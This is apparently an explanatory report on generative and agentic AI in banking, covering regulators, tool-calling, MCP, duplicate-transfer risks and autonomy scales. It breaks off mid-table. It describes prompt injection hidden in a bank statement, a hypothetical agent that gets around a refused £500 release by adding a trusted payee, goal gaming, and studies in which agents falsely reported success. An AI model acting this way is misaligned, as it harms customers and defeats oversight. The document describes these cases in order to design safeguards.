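# Agentic and generative AI in regulated finance: the difference between producing content and taking action

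## Analytics, generated content and action

Banks, insurers and investment firms now use both generative and agentic AI, often built on the same model. A generative system produces content for someone to use, such as a summary, a draft letter or code. An agentic system, or agent, works towards a goal and can itself change a customer's record, move money or place an order on an exchange. The difference matters particularly in finance because firms generally need official permission to look after other people's money and answer to public authorities for how they do it.

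Generative and agentic AI are both recent. Fixed rules and narrow machine-learning models have long supported fraud detection, credit scoring and underwriting (deciding whom to lend to or insure, and on what terms), according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Foundation models came later. Developers train them on large, mixed collections of data, and firms can adapt them to many tasks. They made up 17% of the AI uses UK firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). When the Bank and the FCA repeated the survey in 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems, and 86% of firms used AI of some kind, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The categories and samples differ between the two years, so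 the figures show the direction of change but not a reliable growth rate.

### One customer, three uses

If a customer has missed two credit card payments, her bank could use AI to estimate something about her, write something for her, or take action on her account.

Analytics turns data about a customer, such as her income, balances and repayment history, into an estimate, such as a 12% probability that she will default within a year. The estimate has no effect until a credit officer reads it and makes a decision, or the bank's ordinary software compares it with a threshold and applies a rule written by bank staff, such as blocking new spending for anyone above 10%. In the usual arrangement described in *Evolution of Financial AI*, a survey of the field (Asaad, 2026), staff receive a score or flag with little context and have to work out what it means, gather more evidence and fit it into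 a wider decision.

In US bank supervision, "model" means roughly this kind of estimator. *Model Risk Management* (2026), joint guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other federal bank supervisors, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. Model risk management is a bank's practices for developing, validating, monitoring and governing the quantitative models it relies on. AI engineers use "model" more broadly, for any trained program, including the large language models that write text. The difference matters in practice because the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope as novel and fast-changing.

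To produce a letter, a bank employee gives the model an instruction and some documents, such as the account notes, the customer's last email and the bank's policy on people in financial difficulty. The model drafts a letter offering the customer a repayment plan, and an employee reads it, then either corrects and sends it or throws it away. Mills describes many current uses that follow this pattern, in which the model summarises a file or drafts a response and a person decides what to do next. A letter that misstates an interest rate can still do real damage if the employee sends it unread, and Mills warns that human review weakens when reviewers have too much to do or trust the output too readily. Even so, a person remains responsible for deciding whether to send the text to the customer.

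The bank could instead give an AI system access to the bank's own systems and a goal, "get this account onto a plan she can afford, within our policy". The output then includes requests to lower her credit limit to £1,500 and set up a monthly payment of £80, which other software carries out. Unless the bank has built in an approval step, the limit has already changed by the time an employee looks at the file.

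British banks were planning such services by the end of 2025. Reuters reported in *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* that Starling, an online bank, expected customers to be able to ask for a personal budget and have an automated tool set up the standing orders (regular automatic payments) and spending trackers for it. An executive at Lloyds said savings might one day move automatically into tax-free accounts if customers had agreed in advance.

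| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what takes the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating | Data about a customer, a payment or a market | A number or a flag, such as a credit score or a fraud probability | An employee who interprets it, or ordinary software that applies a fixed rule |
| Producing content | An instruction, usually with documents or data | A summary, a draft letter, a piece of code | An employee or customer who decides what to do with it, or another program that uses it |
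| Acting | A goal, with tools and permissions | Requests to change a record, move money or place an order | Software that carries out the requests, with or without a person's approval |

Asaad argues that the newer techniques in the table complement the older ones rather than replace them. For example, a model made of decision trees and trained on repayment records may well score loan applicants better than a large language model, and summarising a single earnings call does not require an agent. An agent can also combine these uses. One that handles missed card payments might get a probability from the bank's existing scoring model, draft the letter, and then change the limit. A bank could buy software for either of the first two steps, estimating and writing, without buying an agent.

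### A working definition and its vocabulary

As a working definition, a generative system is an AI system whose output is content that a person or another program must use before anything else changes. An agentic system pursues a goal over several steps and can change something outside itself by calling tools. Official definitions vary, but this one is based on the difference that matters most to a financial firm, which is whether the system can alter an account without a person or another program first using its output.

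Both halves of the definition describe a whole system: the model, the software around it, the data it receives and the permissions it holds. The same large language model can be used in a letter-drafting assistant in one department and an account-changing agent in another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats agents in much the same way. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The request covers only systems whose actions can leave persistent changes outside themselves, and excludes chatbots that are not set up to act autonomously. On this view, one cannot tell whether a particular language model is agentic without knowing what it connects to.

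The model in an agent acts on an account indirectly, by producing a tool call, a structured request such as a function name with its arguments ("change limit", a customer number, an amount), which other software carries out. Orchestration software is the ordinary program around the model that checks and runs its tool calls and returns the results to it. NIST calls this "scaffolding". Read access is permission to look up information, such as a customer's balance, and write access is permission to change a record or start a transaction. The effect of a change also depends on which system it is made in. The production environment is the set of live systems that handle a firm's real customers, accounts and transactions. Firms commonly try out software on test systems with invented customers, where a wrong credit limit affects no real customer.

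Write access determines what an agent is technically able to do. Delegated authority is the set of actions that a person or firm has permitted an agent to take on their behalf, including the limits on those actions. The bank in the example might permit its agent to lower credit limits but never to raise them. The two may not match, and an agent's write access can easily be wider than its delegated authority. Autonomy is how far a system proceeds without a person choosing or approving its steps. An agent with very narrow authority can still have a lot of autonomy, for example if it lowers credit limits all night with nobody watching.

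Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a customer might email a bank statement containing a line of white type on a white background that instructs any AI processing the file to raise the customer's limit. To find out what went wrong, a firm needs an audit trail, the set of records from which it can reconstruct what happened, which system did it and on whose authority.

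DIGIT reports the results of the 2026 UK survey, which put detailed questions about agents to 105 firms. About 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support decisions. Of the firms surveyed, 46% used systems that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% used agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These three groups cover at most 70% of firms, so at least 10% have "agents" that only advise. Under the working definition, a system that advises but cannot change anything outside itself is generative, even if the firm calls it an agent. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of the sensitive tasks of executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

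### Who supervises finance

Financial supervision has two main branches. Prudential regulators check that a firm is sound, meaning that it has enough capital to absorb losses, enough cash to pay people who want their money back, and systems that keep running. Conduct regulators watch how a firm treats its customers and how it behaves in markets. AI agents can raise both kinds of concern. An agent that steers customers into loans they can't afford is a conduct problem, even if the bank profits from it. If a large number of agents all moved deposits out of a bank in the same hour, they could threaten its soundness, which is a prudential problem.

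In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the financial system as a whole, warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market volatility and liquidity pressures (shortages of ready cash). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the committee's interest in what happens when many agents respond to similar information. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published the same month, addressed individual firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in finance.

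The division between the branches is tidier in Britain than in the United States, where several agencies share the banks and some of them do both jobs. The bodies that matter most for agents are these:

- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises US national banks.
- The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the companies that own banks, along with state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System.
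- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures US bank deposits and supervises state-chartered banks outside that system.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees US securities markets, brokers and investment advisers.
- The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms, under the SEC's oversight.
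- The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of UK banks, insurers and the largest investment firms.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, with duties to protect consumers, market integrity and competition.
- The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is Singapore's central bank and its regulator for both soundness and conduct.

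The two branches agree that a licensed firm is responsible for what others do in its name, whether they are employees, contractors or software. The FCA has applied this directly to AI agents. According to Albu's (2026) summary of its position in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even when a third party supplied the system.

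All of this assumes a licensed firm, but not every business that offers an agent is licensed. The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that do not. *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that in the UK the perimeter depends on the activity, whatever technology performs it. A chatbot that explains in general terms how pensions work will normally fall outside the perimeter. A business may well need authorisation if its agent advises a particular person on her pension or makes payments for her, and Albu reports the FCA's view that calling the business a technology provider does not remove that need. A company could therefore cross the perimeter by adding a tool to a product it already sells.

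Mills sees the turning point as the moment when AI "moves from supporting action to taking action". Supervisors wrote most of their rules before AI could do this. Asaad observes that financial governance has traditionally assumed an identifiable human behind each decision. An estimate or a draft letter usually leaves that human in place, at least on paper, but a system that takes the last step itself may not.

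## How a model's output becomes an action

A large language model can only take in text and produce text. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. If a model writes "transfer £2,500", money moves only when another program reads the output, recognises it as a request and carries it out.

*OpenAI Harmony Response Format* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI's gpt-oss models call tools. The model writes the name of a function, then the arguments in JSON (a common notation for structured data), then a special token that marks the end of the call. The program running the model stops generating text at that token. It passes the name and arguments to the software that performs the function, adds the result to the conversation as a new message, and starts the model again. An ordinary answer ends with a different special token. The model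 only produces text in both cases, and the difference is what the program does next.

### The tool-calling loop

An agent repeats this exchange until the task is finished. In outline, the orchestration software does the following:

```
messages = the bank's instructions + the customer's request
repeat at most 20 times:
    output = model(messages, list of tools)
    if output contains no tool call:
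        send output to the customer and stop
    for each tool call in output:
        if the call passes the checks:
            result = run the tool with the call's arguments
        else:
            result = the reason for refusing the call
        add the call and its result to messages
hand the case to an employee
```

The model receives a list of tools along with its instructions. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that sets out the tool's arguments and their form. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, explains that the list is also text, which the company inserts into the model's instructions. It suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn because accuracy is better with a short list.

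The model's output is either an answer or one or more tool calls. Developers usually let the model choose between them, but they can force it to call a particular tool or turn tool calls off.

The application then inspects and validates the model's request before running anything, according to Aalto University's course material *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*. OpenAI offers a strict mode that automates part of this check by making the arguments fit the schema, so that an amount is always a number. Strict mode doesn't check whether the number is right, or whether the bank has permitted the agent to move that much.

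A check's effectiveness also depends on how tightly it is tied to the action that follows. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) compares three arrangements on 36 simulated attempts at unauthorised financial actions, such as a switched recipient or a replayed request. With no independent check, all 36 went through. With common checks in the orchestration software, 20 did. None got past a separate program that approved one exact action for a single use. All three arrangements accepted the eight legitimate requests. The test involved no live language model, and a mandatory check will stop whatever its designers built it to stop. The results therefore show that the mechanism works as designed, but they are little evidence of how often real agents would fail.

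If the call passes, the orchestration software runs the tool, which is ordinary code. It might be the same payment interface that the bank's mobile app uses. The software then adds the result to the conversation as text and runs the model again on the whole conversation. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call or reaches the limit on rounds.

By then the conversation contains every call and every result. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, calls this kind of record the execution trace and argues that firms need it to reconstruct how an agent used its authority. Firms can build an audit trail from the record if they keep it.

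### From ReAct to the Model Context Protocol

The loop goes back to two research papers. *ReAct*, which researchers at Princeton and Google released in 2022, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking something up in Wikipedia, and added each result to the text before the next step. *Toolformer*, from Meta in 2023, trained a model to choose a tool, such as a calculator, and write the arguments for it. Gong and colleagues cite the two papers as the work that showed that language models could choose actions as well as generate text. Developers now train models directly on tool-call formats.

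Each supplier could still describe its tools in its own way. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to models and calling those tools. In 2025 the company donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. By May 2026 the protocol had become the de facto standard, according to the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

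A program called an MCP server provides the tools. The orchestration software contains an MCP client, which requests the list of tools from the server and later sends it the model's calls. A bank could therefore write one server for its payment system and connect it to any agent product that supports the protocol.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026 and is the largest revision since the protocol's launch. Clients and servers used to keep a session open, but each request now carries everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can handle it (Model Context Protocol project, 2026, *The 2026-07-28 Specification*). A tool can also pause for confirmation. The server replies that it needs an answer from the user, and the client resends the original call with the answer attached. The project counts nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main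 software kits, a figure that reflects developer activity more than the number of agents in use. Its maintainers had planned another release for December 2026 but now aim for 30 March 2027. The project's November 2026 roadmap lists a standard way for agents to identify themselves among its priorities, because the protocol's authorisation is still designed for a person with a browser who is there to give consent.

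MCP lets a server label each tool as read-only, destructive, or safe to repeat. If a tool has no labels, the client is meant to assume that it is destructive and unsafe to repeat. But the labels are only hints, and a badly written or malicious server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The project's *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) advises developers to put their safety guarantees in deterministic controls, which are ordinary code that gives the same output for the same input.

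The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also says there "should" always be a person who can refuse a tool call, but does not require one. The NSA found that many MCP implementations had no authentication and many kept minimal logs or none. Its paper predates the July version of the specification, but a bank that connects its payment system through MCP still has to build access controls, approvals and record-keeping for itself.

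### Moving £2,500 into savings

Suppose a customer has £4,000 in her current account and £600 in a savings account at the same bank. She types, "Keep £1,500 in my current account and put the rest into savings."

A generative system given her balance might return, "You have £4,000 in your current account. To keep £1,500 there, transfer £2,500 to your savings account. Open the app, choose Transfer, enter £2,500 and confirm." The advice is correct, but her money stays where it is until she follows it.

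An agent with three tools could do the job itself, in five calls:

| Call | Arguments | Result returned to the model | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `list_accounts` | none | CUR-1 (current), SAV-1 (savings) | Read |
| 2. `get_balance` | account: CUR-1 | £4,000.00 at 10:02:11 | Read |
| 3. `transfer` | from: CUR-1; to: SAV-1; amount: 2500.00; currency: GBP; key: 7f3a | completed, transaction T-881 | **Write** |
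| 4. `get_balance` | account: CUR-1 | £1,500.00 at 10:02:14 | Read |
| 5. `get_balance` | account: SAV-1 | £3,100.00 at 10:02:14 | Read |

The model then writes "I've moved £2,500 into your savings account, which leaves £1,500 in your current account", and the loop ends because that output contains no tool call. Only the third call changed anything. If the bank removed `transfer` from the list, the system could still look up her balance and tell her what to do, but it would be generative under the working definition.

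The first call has no arguments because the bank already knows who has logged in. OpenAI advises developers to have code supply any value the application already has, which is also safer here because a model that never writes a customer number can't write the wrong one. But the model calculated the amount itself, doing the subtraction without a tool, and wrote £2,500 into the third call.

### Wrong tools, wrong arguments and old balances

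Each of these calls can go wrong, even in a task this short. (Over a longer task, errors can also build on one another.)

The model might pick the wrong tool. If the agent also connects to a budgeting service whose own `transfer` tool only moves money between two categories on a spending chart, the model might call that tool, get back "completed", and tell the customer that her savings are in place. Under MCP, tool names should be unique within a server but may repeat across servers. The specification recommends fixes such as prefixing the tool's name with a server identifier, which could give `payments.transfer` and `budget.transfer`. The bank should choose these identifiers itself, because two servers may report the same server name. Shorter tool lists and clearer descriptions also help. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the tool correctly given only the description the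 model gets.

Wrong arguments are harder to catch because a wrong amount usually looks like a right one. The model could confuse the amount to keep with the amount to move and transfer £1,500. The transfer would pass every schema check because £1,500 is a valid number, and the account has enough money to cover it. The bank could show the customer the amount and the two accounts before the transfer runs. It could also offer a tool called `save_all_above`, with 1500 as its only argument, and have ordinary code calculate how much to transfer. The model would then only need to pass on the customer's own figure, which makes an error less likely.

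Other mistakes produce an error. If the model requests a transfer to SAV-7, which doesn't exist, the payment system will reject the request. Under the MCP specification, clients should pass such errors back to the model in readable form so that it can correct the call and try again.

A balance can also go out of date between two calls. The agent reads a balance of £4,000 at 10:02:11. A second later a £300 card payment leaves the account, and then the £2,500 transfer goes through. The customer ends up with £1,200 in her current account, £300 less than she asked to keep, although the model made no mistake with the information it had. Reading the balance again just before the transfer would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

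Programmers solved this problem long before language models by making the check part of the write. The transfer call takes an extra argument, `leave_at_least: 1500.00`. The bank's ledger (its authoritative record of every account) checks that condition and moves the money in a single operation that no other payment can interrupt. In this case the ledger would reject the transfer and report a balance of £3,700, and the agent could then request £2,200. The `save_all_above` tool would transfer £2,200 on the first attempt if its code did the subtraction inside the same operation.

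### Timeouts and duplicate transfers

The most awkward failure occurs when the agent sends the transfer request and gets no reply within the time limit. The request may have been lost, the bank may have moved the money but its reply was lost, or the request may be in a queue and go through a minute later. The agent can't tell these cases apart, yet they call for different responses. If the request never arrived, the agent should send it again. If the money has already moved, a second request could move another £2,500. Only £1,500 would be left in the account, so the bank would refuse the second transfer unless the customer has an overdraft of at least £1,000. If she does, she could end up £1,000 overdrawn, with the borrowed money in her own savings account.

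*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how agents handle faults such as lost replies and delayed requests. The study ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated episodes on services that included billing and email, and a hidden ledger recorded which actions had actually happened. When only the reply was lost, the six leading models usually checked whether the action had gone through before trying again, and they duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was delayed, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes, because they checked before the first request had arrived, found nothing, and sent a second.

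Li gives a short proof that a better model won't solve this. Li compares a request that has been lost with one that is late. Until the late request arrives, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that reliably finishes the job when the request is lost has to resend it at some point. If the delay is long enough, the agent will also resend the late request and create a duplicate. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In Li's tests, when requests were always 90 seconds late, waiting two minutes led to exactly one action in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour led to exactly one action in only 84% of episodes.

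The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the software attaches to every attempt at the same transfer (7f3a in the table above). The bank's system carries out the transfer at most once for each key, and if it receives the key again, it returns the original result without moving more money. This makes the transfer idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, so an agent that receives no response can safely resend the request with the same key until it gets one. Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of the payments company Stripe, under which the system also rejects a repeated key if the details have changed.

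When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents that reused the original key for a delayed request created no duplicates in 432 attempts. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent their first attempt without a key, and in two cases the agent had invented a new key for the retry.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found in *RetryBench* that a model's choice of key can depend on a few words in the prompt. They gave three OpenAI models a valid key and a useless one. Two always used the valid key. The third, GPT-5.6 Luna, used it in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the useless key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". The tasks came from software engineering, not banking, and the researchers added the useless key as a stress test, so the figures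 don't measure how often such mix-ups happen in practice. Even so, there is little reason to let the model choose the key, and Li recommends that the orchestration software fix one key for each intended action and override anything the model supplies.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes how to make such a key. The software combines the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a block of time, then runs them through a hash function, which turns any input into a short code. Including the block of time lets the customer make the same transfer again next month. The software should store the key and reuse it for retries, because a retry in the next block would otherwise get a new key and the transfer could go through twice.

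The `leave_at_least` condition would also block many duplicates, because a second transfer of £2,500 would take the account below £1,500. But if £3,000 in wages arrived between the two attempts, both transfers would meet the condition, so the bank needs the key as well.

MCP doesn't require any of this. The NSA pointed out that the protocol leaves it to developers to make repeated requests safe, and Li notes that its "idempotent" label is only advisory. Automatic retries can increase errors. When Li's orchestration software resent failed requests without telling the model, the share of episodes with exactly the intended actions fell from 72% to 50%.

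### False reports of success

The model's closing message is also generated text, and it can be wrong about what happened. In Li's study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. A customer or employee reading those reports would have had no reason to check further.

A bank can confirm a transfer to the customer without relying on the model's description of it. The bank's software can look up transaction T-881 in the ledger and use that entry to fill in a fixed confirmation template. If the ledger has no final entry yet, the customer should see that the transfer is pending.

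The lookup has to go to the ledger itself, because many systems answer balance queries from a copy that lags behind. In Li's study, 13.4% of agents that checked before retrying after a lost reply created a duplicate when their source could lag, compared with 0.8% when it was up to date. Across a wider set of faults, agents with no means of checking did better than those with a source to check, because they usually asked a human operator for help.

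Banks already reconcile their records by comparing two sets of entries that should match. They can check an agent's transfers the same way, without relying on what the agent told the customer. Each instruction to transfer money should match exactly one ledger entry. A missing entry suggests that the agent falsely reported success, and a second entry suggests a duplicate transfer.

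## Goals, planning and degrees of autonomy

A programmer could have written the five calls in the savings transfer in advance. Much of a bank's work is less predictable. An analyst investigating a suspicious payment decides what to check next based on what she has just found, and an agent can do the same.

### One fraud alert, two designs

Suppose a bank's monitoring software holds a £740 payment from a customer in Bristol to an account she has never paid before, in the name of a holiday cottage near Inverness. To clear the alert, the bank has to decide whether to release the payment, cancel it or find out more.

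In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the steps and calls a language model at one of them:

1. Ordinary software collects the last 90 days of payments from the customer's current account, her address and the payee's name.
2. The model reads this material and returns one of three labels ("fits her pattern", "doesn't fit" or "unclear") with a short explanation.
3. If the label is "fits her pattern" and the payment is under £1,000, the software releases it. Otherwise the alert joins the analysts' queue.

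The cottage payment doesn't look like anything else on the account, so an analyst gets it.

An agent would instead receive a goal, such as "Resolve this alert. Release the payment if there is good evidence that it is genuine, cancel it if there is good evidence of fraud, and otherwise refer it to an analyst." It would also have tools for looking things up, messaging the customer, and releasing or cancelling payments. One run might go like this:

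1. The agent reads the customer's past payments and finds none to this payee.
2. It calls a service that checks whether the payment came from her usual phone, but the service times out.
3. It reads the login record instead, which shows her usual phone and her fingerprint. She probably made the payment herself, though she could still be paying a fraudster.
4. It searches her other accounts and finds two train tickets to Inverness on a joint account.
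5. It looks up the payee and finds that 31 other customers have paid the same account over three years, with no reports of fraud.
6. It releases the payment, records its evidence and stops.

No programmer chose that order, and with a different customer the agent might have stopped after one lookup, or sent a message and waited for a reply.

The fixed workflow is much easier to test. It makes one model call with three possible labels, so the bank can run it on 10,000 old alerts and count the mistakes. An agent with six lookup tools, each used at most once, could follow 1,956 different sequences before reaching a decision. The bank can still measure how often the final decision is right, but it can't test every sequence. Old case files are also less useful for testing an agent, because the agent may look for evidence that nobody collected at the time.

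### What it means for software to pursue a goal

The software in the second design does not need to want anything. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, acknowledge that some people doubt artificial agents can form true intentions, and use "intention" to mean whatever prompts an action. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes agentic AI by what it does. The system receives a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks, chooses and calls tools, observes the results and revises its approach.

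The goal is text in the model's instructions. Ideally it comes with a test that ordinary software can run, such as checking whether the alert now has a final status and a written reason. That test can confirm that the agent has finished, but not that it decided correctly. The wording of the goal also matters, because an agent asked to clear as many alerts as possible could do so by releasing every payment.

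The agent also needs a record of its progress. For a short task, the conversation is enough. But if the agent messages the customer at six in the evening and she replies the next morning, the orchestration software must have saved what the agent had checked and what it was waiting for. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that an agent without lasting memory can't keep track of a long workflow, and that one without planning can't break a complex case into parts.

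Replanning got the agent past the failed phone check and is its main practical advantage over the fixed workflow. It can also cause trouble, because a refusal can look much like a fault. Suppose the bank allows the agent to release payments only up to £500. The release tool rejects the £740 payment, and the agent looks for another way to reach its goal. It might add the cottage to the customer's list of trusted payees, after which the monitoring software would let the payment through. The orchestration software should therefore distinguish refusals from faults and send refusals to an employee.

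Finally, the agent needs a rule for stopping when it hasn't succeeded. The bank might allow 15 tool calls and a two-hour wait for the customer before an analyst takes over. Without a limit, an agent that never found conclusive evidence could keep looking while the customer lost her booking.

The fixed workflow does almost no planning, yet it can release payments all night with no employee present. How much a system plans is therefore separate from how much people supervise it.

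### Five levels, defined by the user's role

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations to sort their own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation are a later example. The framework adopts five levels of autonomy for AI agents from Feng and colleagues, who define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to work without its user's involvement. Each level is named after the role left to the user.

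| Level | User's role | What the user does | With a fraud alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent when needed | The analyst decides what to check, and the agent fetches and summarises it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time | The agent traces the payee while the analyst phones the customer |
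| 3 | Consultant | Offers knowledge and preferences while the agent leads | The agent investigates, and asks the analyst what she makes of the train tickets |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and clears obstacles | The agent decides to release the payment and waits for the analyst to approve |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent down | The agent clears the alert alone |

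Levels 2 and 3 differ in how much control the user has. A collaborator (level 2) can edit the agent's work or take it over, while a consultant (level 3) may only be able to pause the agent and send it comments. Levels 3 and 4 differ in the kind of input the user gives. In the researchers' example, an agent is writing a report on the economics of generative AI. At level 3, it might prompt the user for her format preferences. At level 4, it has already chosen a format and prompts her only to confirm it.

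An agent makes more use of an analyst's knowledge by asking an open question than by requesting approval for a decision it has already made. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve requests without checking them, and they offer no solution. They consider level 4 best for large numbers of low-stakes decisions and level 1 well suited to high-stakes expert work. They also observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none. A bank that puts an "approve" button in front of every large payment moves its agent from level 5 to level 4, but may not make the payments much safer.

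Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI system. In the cottage example, the bank's monitoring software raised the alert, so on a literal reading that software is the user. Likewise, an agent that takes every instruction from another agent would be at level 1 even if no employee ever saw its work. A bank using the scale to describe human oversight therefore has to specify which person is the user.

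It also has to specify which scale it means. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, sets out these levels alongside an older scale by Morris and colleagues (2023). In the older scale, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, whereas in the newer one the *user* is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A supplier who describes a product as "level 3" or "a consultant" could therefore mean different things.

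Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision. Their report-writing agent has the same model, tools and computer at all five levels of autonomy, and only how it interacts with the user changes. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A developer that added a tool would have to renew the certificate.

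One proposed way to find an agent's level of autonomy is to run it on a set of tasks with no help, then add more help in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The less help it needs, the higher its level. This seems to mix autonomy with competence. An agent that never asks anyone anything and often fails would need a lot of help to pass, so it would receive a low level even though nothing in its design would stop it from acting alone. For a bank, the approval steps built into the software are probably better evidence of an agent's autonomy.

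### High autonomy with little power, and the reverse

An agent's autonomy, meaning how freely it works, is separate from how much it can change. Feng and colleagues call the latter agency and treat it as the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day, processing thousands of sums that nobody checks.

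For systems in regulated settings, Safin and Balta gave agency its own five-level scale. They consider both what a system can change and what information it can access.

| Agency level | What the system can do | With a fraud alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work only on material someone gives it | Summarise a case file that an analyst has pasted in |
| 2 | Use safe local tools, with no access to external systems | Check the file for missing fields |
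| 3 | Read external sources | Look up the customer's payments and the payee's history |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Add a draft note for an analyst to edit |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | Release the payment |

Write access begins at level 4. Safin and Balta stress that approval doesn't affect whether an action is reversible. A payment to a fraudster is just as hard to recover even if a manager approved it.

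Autonomy and the power to act are separate scales, so a system can be high on one and low on the other. Safin and Balta call one such design a "Supertool". It can update official records or send formal notices, but only when a person triggers each step. A fraud analyst might use one to cancel payments, block cards and issue refunds. The opposite design, the "Autonomous Monitor", works without supervision but can't alter any official record. Their example scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard. A bank could use one to read every fraud alert overnight and summarize the evidence for analysts to read in the morning.

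Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and agency as properties that a designer can set separately. Safin and Balta agree that the two are different but argue that they can't be set independently, because people catch fewer errors when an agent works alone. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 alerts a night and gets 1% of them wrong, and an analyst who checks every decision catches eight of the ten errors. If the errors are poor summaries, missing all ten would waste some of an analyst's morning. If they are wrongly released payments of £740 each, the loss could be £7,400 without the analyst's checks and £1,480 with them. The case for keeping a person involved therefore gets stronger as an agent's mistakes become more expensive.

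This is more an argument about design than a finding. Safin and Balta draw curves that join equally workable combinations of autonomy and agency, but they describe the chart as a sketch that assumes no formal relationship, and their two worked examples come from the public sector. They also accept that better models make more designs workable. A task that needs human approval with one model might be safe without approval when a stronger model does it.

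Checkpoints and escalation are two easily confused ways to bring people back into an agent's work. With a checkpoint, the agent pauses at a fixed step, whatever it has produced. With escalation, the agent triggers the pause itself, for example because the evidence conflicts or the case is outside its remit. Checkpoints are easier to audit because everyone knows in advance where they are. Escalation saves more staff time, but it works only if the system can recognise cases it can't handle.

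In one worked example, a public body wanted incoming documents sorted, summarised and emailed to the right department. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but as the system's accuracy improved, they left that step out and sent only the uncertain cases to a person. Two features of this example may not carry over to a bank. First, the system used a classifier's confidence score to select cases for review, and such a score is easier to test than a language model's assessment of its own work. The agents in Li's experiments usually reported success even when they had duplicated an action. Second, employees who received a misdirected email could notice the mistake, whereas a fraudster who receives a payment by mistake is unlikely to report it.

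Another method, write staging, reduces agency instead. The agent drafts a change, and the official record doesn't change until someone confirms the draft. This turns a level 5 action into a level 4 one, provided the bank's systems can hold a payment in draft.

### How much autonomy financial firms grant

Figures on the adoption of agents vary widely, partly because people disagree about what an agent is. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026), an October article in the trade publication Risk.net, advised readers to treat claims of AI adoption sceptically because there was no clear definition and no clear way to measure the return. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey gives some support to the point about measurement, as 55% of financial firms, and 76% of large ones, found it difficult to measure the value of their AI.

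In December 2025, Reuters reported the research firm Gartner's forecast that 40% of financial firms would be using AI agents by the end of 2026. By summer 2026, 80% of the firms that answered the UK regulators' detailed questions already had them. The forecast may have been too low, but the two figures may also count different things.

| Survey | Respondents | Pilots | In use | Power to act, or autonomy |
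|---|---|---|---|---|
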